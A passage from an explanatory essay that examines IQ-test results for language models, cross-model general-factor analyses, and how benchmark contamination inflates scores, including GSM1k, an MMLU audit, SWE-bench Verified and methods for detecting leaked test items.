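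Verbal IQ correlates highly with full-scale IQ among the people used to norm the test. Roivainen relied on this correlation to conclude that ChatGPT "appears to be very intelligent by any human standards". The inference is valid only if the correlation also holds for ChatGPT. Roivainen had doubts about the result because ChatGPT failed an easy riddle. When asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it did not know which Sebastian was meant.

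The Google researchers tested the missing part a year later. They gave their ten models up to eleven subtests of the fourth edition, and two clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted them with the norms for ages 25 to 29. Six of the models could take images, and these also did four perceptual subtests: matrices, puzzles that require fitting pieces together, balancing scales, and saying what is missing from a picture. The researchers could not give the timed subtests in a comparable way, so no model has a full-scale IQ. These are the results for four of the six:

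| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The verbal scores agree with Roivainen's, but the perceptual scores differ greatly from what those verbal scores would predict in a person. The gap between verbal and perceptual scores ranged from 64 to 89 points in the six models, and only about 0.2% of the people in the norm sample had a gap that large. GPT-4 Turbo's three scores average 112, which would suggest a fairly bright person but doesn't describe any of the model's abilities.

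Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores were uneven even among the verbal subtests. It got the top score on general information but did worse than about nine in ten people on vocabulary, though both subtests measure crystallised ability in people.

Five of the six models, including Claude 3 Opus, scored at the 0.1st percentile on matrices. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded Opus, scored at the 25th percentile on matrices and the 50th on the balance problems. The weakness was therefore already shrinking in 2024, at least on some tasks.

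### Eighteen models on an older test

Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, gave a larger group of 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, a test with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, adds that the test was a self-scoring one first published in 1996, and that the researchers turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers.

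The largest models had estimated IQs of 111 to 131, and the smallest, with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), had 89 to 110. The best models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right and 53% of the numerical ones. No model solved more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles, and every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern.

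A person with a visual IQ of 103 would be about average and could count at least some of the shapes. The score is also far above the perceptual scores that the Google researchers found in models of about the same generation. The two tests use different items and norms, and the older one was designed for people to score themselves. But a person would probably get roughly similar results on both, so a gap of 20 to 50 points is a reason not to treat a model's "visual IQ" as a single quantity.

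The numerical results also seem inconsistent with the Wechsler scores. Petrova reports that Abdelkarim and colleagues attribute the failures on missing numbers partly to the models' difficulty in holding information temporarily during several steps of arithmetic. That difficulty could fairly be called poor working memory, yet models had scored above 99% of people on working memory in the Wechsler tests.

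Two further experiments changed how the models took the test. The first compared the creative, precise and balanced modes of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode had an estimated IQ of up to 132, the precise mode did slightly worse and the balanced mode did worst. In the second experiment, one model answered a question, another criticised the answer, a third suggested a revision and the first tried again. Criticism from a large model improved a small model's results, but criticism from a small model made a large model's results worse because it gave up correct answers. Large models gained almost nothing from criticising themselves. An IQ from this study therefore reflects the model's instructions and any help from other models, as well as the model itself.

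Abdelkarim and colleagues still see value in IQ tests as a standard way to track models over time. For that purpose, a test need not measure the same ability in models as in people, since it compares models with earlier models, and with people only when a score is converted to an IQ.

### The same puzzle as text and as an image

People with normal sight rarely misread the picture in a matrix puzzle, so their scores mostly reflect their reasoning. A model may score low either because it misreads the picture or because it does not find the rule. Describing the puzzle in words rules out misreading the picture, but whoever writes the description does part of the task for the model, much as Evans did for ANALOGY when he typed in the figures.

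The clearest comparison holds the reasoning constant and changes only the format. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did this in their 2026 study with 39 balance puzzles in text and 39 in images, built on the same equations. An easy one states that three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses and asks what balances one yellow triangle. They also made up new matrix-style patterns, and pictures from which they had removed something essential. These are the percentages correct for six Google models, from oldest to newest:

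| Model | Balance puzzles, text | Balance puzzles, image | Patterns | Missing part of a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than twice as many balance puzzles in text as in images. Since the equations were the same, much of its trouble with the images must have come from reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well in both formats.

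Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models' architecture biases them towards language, and that more data and computing power may not overcome this. Their figures fit that conclusion poorly, because the gap on matched puzzles disappeared over successive versions of the same model family. Scores on picture completion also improved, though more slowly. With only 39 to 49 items per test, small differences between neighbouring models mean little. The researchers give no human results for the new items, so nobody can convert a score of 80% to a percentile. Their paper also includes Wechsler scores, but these repeat the 2024 models' scores.

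Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the box game, matrices and a card-sorting test, presenting each task both as text and as images. In the card-sorting test, the player has to work out an unstated rule, such as "match by colour", and notice when it changes. The models did better with text than with images on all three tasks. GPT-5's score on the box game rose from .63 to .99 when the researchers added a description to the images, though the description contained nothing the images did not already show. The format of the box game made no significant difference for the eleven people.

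The matrices are weaker evidence because the text and image versions used different puzzles. The text puzzles were patterns of letters and symbols, and people got about 44% of them right, with nine people tested for each way of answering. In an earlier study, people got 81% of the image puzzles right. The text puzzles may have been harder, though Haznitrama and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people and models have opposite strengths.

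By early 2026 the visual weakness was much smaller than in the Wechsler study, but it had not disappeared. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which got a perfect score on the easy image version of the box game, averaged .79 on the hard one and varied a lot between runs. *MentisOculi* (2026) reports larger failures on visual problems that require several steps. On all but one task, the models other than Gemini 3 did not reliably beat chance even at the easiest level. No model did at the hardest level. The newest models in these studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the results do not cover models released later that year.

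### A general factor across models

An uneven profile does not rule out a general factor. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the positive manifold fails for models once perceptual tests are included, because each model scored much lower on one kind of test than on the other. But the positive manifold depends on whether the models that score higher on one kind also score higher on the other. In their results, verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about .5 across the six models. Six models are far too few to establish anything, especially with five of them at or near the bottom of the perceptual scale, but the correlation does not support their conclusion.

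A proper factor analysis needs hundreds of models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, got them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They put together twelve tests from existing benchmarks and sorted them under four of the broad human abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics.

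The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged .73, compared with .45 to .50 for people. Ilić and Gignac first tried a statistical model with a general factor above the four abilities, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, but it gave impossible values. A version with one general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined fitted acceptably. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Part of the difference may be due to the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores very repeatable, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed.

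Haznitrama and colleagues looked for common factors in published results for 156 models on ten benchmarks, following the example of Burnell and colleagues in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They used principal axis factoring, which analyses only the variation that tests share. A single factor accounted for 75% of the total variation, and every benchmark had a loading above .76 on it.

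The pattern is strong, but it has several possible explanations, starting with model size. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at .54 with the number of parameters, with most of the gain below ten billion. Developers also train models on different amounts of text, and more training tends to raise all the scores at once. Sühr and colleagues therefore suggest that the general factor may reflect only the amount of computing used in training. If so, a new benchmark's correlation with old ones doesn't show that it measures intelligence, because the old ones may not measure it either.

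The training data could also produce correlations between test scores. Developers draw on much the same web pages, which cover law, medicine and marketing, so a model that learns more from the web learns more about all of these subjects. People usually have to choose which to study. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a test of law, ethics and philosophy correlated at .98 with a test of health and medicine.

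The third explanation is that many of the models are related. Developers often take an existing model and train it a little further, so hundreds of entries on a website may descend from a few originals. Suppose half the models in a sample descend from a strong original and average 70% on each of two tests, and the other half descend from a weak one and average 40%. Within each family, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the two tests are unrelated. Each family average is 15 points from the overall average, so

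correlation = 15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 225 ÷ 250 = .90

The correlation comes entirely from the difference between two models, even though it looks like a finding about hundreds. To address this problem, Ilić and Gignac filtered the models in three ways, with samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591, and got very similar results each time. But the strictest filter compared models' names and numbers of parameters, so two related models with sufficiently different names could both stay in the sample.

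The factor may be real even if these explanations are correct. Human *g* may also be a summary of several causes, and size could be one reason why some models are more able than others. But a factor among models only ranks models against each other. It does not show that the tests have the same loadings in models as in people, as invariance requires. Matrices are a standard way to measure *g* in people, but in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, models' scores on image matrices had almost no correlation (.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. This evidence is weak because it comes from ten models at most.

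Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill and knowledge acquired through training. Gignac defines intelligence in terms of novel tasks, and the study could not establish which questions were novel to which models. Two of the three tests of fluid reasoning consisted of mathematics problems, and the study included no matrix puzzles. Ilić and Gignac think that models may partly meet Detterman's stricter challenge, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases, and they make mistakes that most people would not.

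Factor analysis could not settle this even with better tests. Students who get good marks in history tend to get good marks in chemistry, so measures of achievement correlate positively with one another, just as intelligence tests do.

### Are human tests and language models incompatible?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that language models are fundamentally incompatible with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of intelligence, and that giving them tests based on it is a category error. As evidence, the paper compares two ways of marking 1,800 answers. One gave a point only for an exact match with the expected answer. In the other, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only .175. On crystallised knowledge, every model scored 100% by exact matching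 but between 25% and 62% from the judge.

Reddy calls that last result statistically impossible under valid measurement and takes it as proof that the human framework breaks down. A marking fault is much more likely. If an answer is identical to the expected one, a judge checking for the same idea should nearly always accept it. The 100% is even harder to believe given Reddy's own example, in which a model asked for the capital of France answered with a full sentence about Paris and exact matching gave it zero. The judge's instructions, as printed, also assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers.

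The IQs have problems too. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121.4 by one method of calculation and 80.7 by another. The judge gave Claude 3 Opus higher marks than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four areas, yet Claude's IQ by the first method is 85. Reddy does not state which human average and standard deviation the formula uses. The paper's list of nine models includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice.

Even with careful marking, this design could not establish Reddy's claim. A person who answered in full sentences would also fail exact matching, but that would not show that the person was incompatible with intelligence tests. To test the claim, researchers would have to give people and models the same items, mark the answers in the same way and compare which items are hard for each group.

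Reddy is right that the form of the answer matters, and Haznitrama and colleagues give better evidence for it. They gave models the same text matrices twice, once with eight options and once with a blank to fill in. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with the options (56% to 54%) but much lower without them (38.5% to 60.5%).

The same researchers also compared which parts of their tasks were hard for people and for each model. The difficulty rankings of two people typically correlated at about .79. The rankings for GPT-5 (.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (.79) correlated with people's about as strongly, which is evidence against a general incompatibility. The correlations for the other eight models were close to zero or negative.

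## Test items in the training data

Premise 3 is that the items were new to the machine. Psychologists can usually assume this about people, because publishers sell clinical tests only to qualified professionals, so few people see the items beforehand. But a language model may have trained on the items, because many tests and their answers are on the web.

### What counts as contamination

Contamination includes close copies of test items as well as the items themselves, and how much it can help depends on what the training data contain. Take the number series 3, 6, 11, 18, which continues with 27:

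| What the training data contain | Example | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The item with its answer | "3, 6, 11, 18, ? Answer: 27" | The answer |
| The item alone | "3, 6, 11, 18, ?" | Familiarity with the question, but no answer |
| A paraphrase or translation | "Welche Zahl folgt auf 3, 6, 11 und 18? 27." | The answer, if the model connects the two versions |
| A discussion of the solution | "The steps are 3, 5 and 7, so the next one is 9" | The answer, and a method for similar series |

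Discussion of the test items is the hardest to judge, because a model that picks up the method from it and applies that method to a different series has learned something useful, as a pupil does from a worked example. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, therefore distinguish training on the test items from training on many other problems of the same kind, which can also raise a score.

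Some test questions are meant to be answered from memory. In an example that Nwadike and colleagues take from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, test-takers must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer, "appeal to ignorance", can't be deduced from the question, which tests whether a person has come across the term before. Contamination still matters here if the model remembers only that question and would fail a differently worded one about the same fact. On a matrix puzzle, any remembered answer defeats the purpose, because the puzzle is meant to test reasoning.

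*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes four of the ways test items get into training data. Developers who collect web pages in bulk may pick up a benchmark's published files. They may also pick up blog posts, forum threads and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Later, when they fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of questions and good answers), some of those questions may come from a benchmark. Finally, a developer may add test items on purpose to rank higher. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the items were included by accident or on purpose.

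### How much memorised answers add

Suppose a system can solve half the items on a test but has also memorised the answers to 30% of them. It gets all of the memorised items right and half of the others:

expected score = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

If people average 50% on the test, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a score of 65% is one standard deviation above the average. That gives the system an IQ of 115 instead of 100, even though its ability to solve the problems has not changed.

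More generally, if *m* is the share of items the system has memorised, and *p* is the chance that it would have solved those items anyway,

gain = *m* × (1 − *p*)

The example assumes that the memorised items are as hard as the rest, so *p* is 0.5. But Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue without offering data that easy items leak more often, because specialists write the hardest ones in controlled settings and share them less widely. If they are right, and the system would have solved 90% of the memorised items anyway, the gain is only 3 points and the IQ is 103. If the leaked items are instead hard, and the system would have solved only 10% of them, the gain is 27 points and the IQ is 127. How much leaked items inflate a score therefore depends on their difficulty as well as their share of the test.

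The formula also limits how much a strong system can gain from memorisation. A system that could solve 95% of a test without it gains at most 5 percentage points, even if it has memorised every answer.

Moreover, *m* is the share of items the system has memorised, which may be much smaller than the share in its training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added benchmark questions to the training data of small language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, repeating some questions as many as 144 times, and varied the amount of other text. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 word fragments per parameter. At that amount, even minor contamination raised the models' scores on the leaked questions. With more than five times as much text, the models could forget even questions repeated 144 times. Many companies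 now train their models on more text per parameter than that.

This is reassuring if a question appeared a few times early in a model's training. It is less reassuring if the question was in the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning comes last and leaves little time for forgetting. Larger models also tend to memorise more.

### Tracking AI

The best-known attempt to measure contamination in an IQ test is Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI. It gives AI models two quizzes, one public and one unpublished, and compares each model's scores on the two.

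The public one is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which anyone can take online. It has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute time limit, and it gives an IQ between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway warns that it is no substitute for a professional test.

Lott noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the pictures, so he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. *AIs ranked by IQ* reports that in March 2024 ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, for an IQ of 85. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1, released later that year, got 25 right, for an IQ of 120. The 12 additional correct answers raised the IQ by 35 points, or about 3 points each.

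Since o1 might have trained on the public puzzles, Lott wrote new ones and kept them offline. The newsletter What's brewing in AI reports that every model did worse on the new puzzles but that o1 kept its lead. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* gives both scores for several models in April 2025, each an average of the model's last seven attempts. AIgazine's *Grok4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* adds a later model from xAI:

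| Model | Public quiz | Unpublished quiz | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro, given images | 86 | 97 | −11 |

Contamination could explain the positive gaps, but only if it were extensive. At 3 IQ points per puzzle, o3's gap of 20 points is about 7 of the 35 puzzles, or 20% of the quiz. An IQ of 116 corresponds to about 24 correct answers, so o3 could presumably solve about 68% of the puzzles without having memorised the answers. By the formula above, *m* would have to be 0.20 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.6, which means o3 would have to have memorised the answers to about 21 puzzles. This is possible for a quiz that has been online for years.

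The unpublished quiz may also be harder. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that the quiz's creators designed it to match the Mensa quiz in difficulty, while CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls it harder. Giving both quizzes to the same group of people could settle this. Without that comparison, the IQs from the unpublished quiz are hard to interpret. CryptoSlate also criticises Tracking AI for not explaining how it converts scores to IQs.

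If the unpublished quiz were harder by the same amount for every model, however, the gaps should all be similar, and they range from −11 to 31. Some of this spread is probably chance. A test taker with a 70% chance on each of 35 puzzles has a standard deviation of

√(35 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 puzzles

or about 8 IQ points. Two equally hard quizzes could therefore easily give scores 10 points apart. Averaging seven attempts doesn't remove this kind of luck, because the puzzles are the same each time. The gaps for Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 are thus weak evidence of anything, while those for GPT-4o and o3 are harder to dismiss.

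Memorised answers also cannot explain why o1 Pro, when given the puzzles as images, did worse on the public Mensa quiz than on Lott's own. The Mensa pictures may have been harder for it to read.

By 2026 the best models had reached the top of the public quiz's scale. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* shows Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro tied at 145, and VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 in the same ranking. CryptoSlate reports 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which is above the top of Mensa Norway's scale. Once models get nearly every puzzle right, the public quiz can no longer rank them, and the gap between a model's scores on the public and unpublished quizzes mostly reflects how it does on the unpublished one.

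The best scores on the unpublished quiz were still below the maximum in July 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 136 on it, including in the version that takes images. Claude 5 Fable scored 130, while GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus scored between 117 and 123. The best score was 20 points higher than o3's fifteen months earlier. Leaks from the Mensa quiz cannot explain that rise, because the unpublished quiz uses different puzzles, but training on many puzzles of the same kind could explain it.

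Jaš and Gams, in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, used Tracking AI's scores up to September 2025 to predict later ones. They projected an IQ of 140 on the unpublished quiz by June 2026, and that prediction was close. They also projected 160 on the public quiz by May 2026, though scores on that quiz can't exceed 145. They suggest that older models do relatively well on the public quiz because they may have trained on its questions, but newer models have had at least as much opportunity to do so.

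### GSM1k

A better comparison needs new items that have been shown to be as hard as the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI produced such a set for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical problem takes several steps, such as working out how much money someone has left after buying three items and returning one.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers matched GSM1k to the original set, GSM8K, on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how well people did. People shown a new problem among old ones could pick it out little better than by chance. A model that scores much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably benefited from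 earlier exposure to GSM8K.

Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in the revised version. Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the original problems. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, so memorised text is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained some models on very similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

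The leading models' scores may have dropped only slightly because the models had memorised few of the problems, or because they had memorised many that they could solve anyway. Either way, contamination had barely inflated their scores on this test. The same models might still gain a lot from leaked answers on a test they found hard.

### An audit of MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar examined contamination in MMLU with three experiments on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. Their audit is more recent than GSM1k, but its evidence is weaker.

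In the first experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar searched online for nine questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all, entering the first 150 characters of each into a search engine. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results, along with the correct answer. They found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, with the highest rate in science and mathematics (18.1%). The highest rate for a single subject was 66.7%, in philosophy, where six of the nine questions were contaminated.

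A question on the web today may not have been in a particular model's training data, and a search engine may miss one that was. The audit also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points overall and 5.4 in science and mathematics. Reddy M and Karmakar calculated these figures by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4 (0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 for science and mathematics). They did not compare how models did on contaminated and clean questions.

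In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also referred to people and things indirectly instead of naming them. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
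| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |

Llama and Qwen lost more than 13 points from the rewording alone, as one would expect if they relied on familiar phrasing. But GPT-4o, which reworded the questions, may have made some harder or changed their meaning, and no one tested people on both versions to check. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them.

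The audit also contains inconsistencies. Reddy M and Karmakar report an average drop from the original to the indirect version of 7.0 points when they average by model and 11.5 when they average by subject, though the models and questions are the same and each subject has about 17 questions. They also say that the largest drops, in law and ethics, match the subjects with the most contamination. But the law and ethics subjects they tested, professional law and moral scenarios, are not among the fifteen most contaminated. They support the match by citing other subjects, such as accounting and philosophy.

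The third experiment tested whether models could fill in a missing word or a missing wrong answer, and counted 72.5% of the questions as memorised. That figure is probably far too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. DeepSeek-R1 never restored a missing word exactly, while the other models did so at least half the time. It also never restored a wrong answer exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%.

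Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that R1 had memorised the content of the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the software marked R1's entire reply, including its reasoning. A long reply will almost never match a single missing word exactly, but it will often contain half the words of a missing answer. If the software misread the replies, that would also explain why R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, hardly better than guessing among four options, when its developer had reported about 91% on MMLU.

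### SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks are particularly prone to contamination because the answers may be public before the test exists. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. Software tests then check whether the change works. Programmers had already fixed these problems, so the original solutions are online in the projects' records.

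OpenAI helped create the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers check the tasks, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). One reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found that leading models, including its competitors', could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for certain tasks.

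The other reason was that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that were not in the task description.

Leaked solutions raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors do not simply cancel out, because remembering a solution can help a model pass a faulty test. For example, a test might require the new code to use a function name that the description does not give. A model that solves the problem by reasoning will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly without having seen the fixes might score as low as 84%. The best models already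 scored about 81%, and much of the remaining room for improvement was on tasks where remembering the fix could help more than programming well.

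## Detecting contamination and keeping tests unseen

OpenAI could tell that models had trained on fixes from SWE-bench Verified because the models reproduced them. The evidence is seldom that direct, so researchers usually have to search the training text for test items or look for traces of them in the model's behaviour. Test makers can also try to write items that no model could have trained on.

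### Searching the training text

The most common check looks for word sequences that a test item shares with the training text. A program cuts each item into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words and stores them in an index. It then checks every eight-word run of the training text against the index and marks any document with a match for removal. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Short runs cause false alarms, because unrelated multiple-choice questions can have the same list of options, while long runs miss copies with small edits.

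Only someone who has the training text can run this check, and that usually means the developer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the models' training data for matches with 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of reasoning examples. Because this is a share of documents, not of test items, a low rate could still involve many test items. In a set of 10 million documents, it would be 2,600 documents, while GSM8K's whole test has 1,319 problems. The developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. They acknowledge that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

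In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword test questions until an overlap check no longer flagged them. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. In the reworded version, they produce 16 eggs each day, and the rest of the problem is changed in the same way. The numbers and the solution are the same, but the two versions share no run of more than four words.

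The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the reworded questions and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. The model went through the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, which is much more exposure than an accidental leak would give.

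Naturally occurring paraphrases of test items are common too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose full training data is public. They counted a document as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found duplicates of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran several companies' published filters on these duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

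The MBPP figure needs some care. One of its exercises is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers do all the time in ordinary code. A filter that caught every such "duplicate" would have to throw out a lot of normal programming text, so for easy items it is doubtful that a clean training set is even possible. But the filters also failed at their own job. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were in Olmo 3's data word for word, although its developers had screened for overlap. (They have since fixed the error.)

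A more thorough search has two stages. Software first converts every text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the training documents closest to each test item. A language model then judges whether each pair contains the same problem. Yang and colleagues introduced this method, and Spiesberger and colleagues used a version of it. It finds far more duplicates than word matching, but it takes a lot of computation, and the judge in the Olmo study still missed 30% of one class of CodeForces duplicates.

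### Asking the model to finish an item

Anyone who can use a model can check for contamination by giving it the first part of a test item and seeing whether it supplies the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) does this with a general prompt and a guided prompt, which directs the model towards the exact text in the dataset. In one example, GPT-4 completed the item exactly with the guided prompt but not with the general one. Such a difference suggests that the model is recalling the item and not just writing a plausible ending.

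Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave two open models the first 60% of each problem from several mathematics tests. These are the percentages of problems for which each model wrote the remaining 40% exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 |

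The last two tests are newer than both models. When Qwen saw only 60% of each question, it also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2% of the LiveMathBench problems. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about 2²⁴, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

These results are hard to explain without contamination, but less extreme ones are ambiguous because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed three, though neither can have seen them. The test can also miss contamination. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on a reworded copy will not reproduce the original wording.

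### Low-probability words

A model can recognise a text without being able to recite it. As it reads, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) given the tokens before it. Text from its training data should contain fewer surprises. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) turns this into a score called Min-K%:

Min-K% = average of log *p*(token | preceding tokens) over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability

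Suppose a test item has ten tokens and K is 20, so that only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score, which is the average of their natural logarithms, is −3.9. If training on the item has raised the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4. The tester chooses a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as training data. The method uses only the least likely tokens because most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

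Min-K% uses a model's token probabilities to detect whether a text was in its training data, but companies often do not release these probabilities. The method also mistakes predictable text for text the model has seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text as training data if it consists of common words. This is a serious weakness when checking intelligence tests, because their instructions and items are often short and plain.

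Methods that check for contamination one text at a time may hardly work. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three of the assumptions behind such methods. Methods based on these assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing on data used to train language models. One explanation is that current models learn what kinds of text are likely rather than memorising individual passages. If so, a single exposure to an item is hard to detect partly because it has little effect.

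### The order of the items

The most rigorous method tests for a whole benchmark at once. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the fact that researchers publish a benchmark as a file, with its items in some arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more likely than any other. A model that trained on the file has had practice at predicting the second item after the first, the third after the second, and so on. The basic version of the test has three steps:

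1. Join the items in their published order and have the model compute the log probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items and compute it again. Do this for 99 random orders.
3. Count the random orders that the model finds more likely than the published one, and compute

*p* = (count + 1) ÷ (99 + 1)

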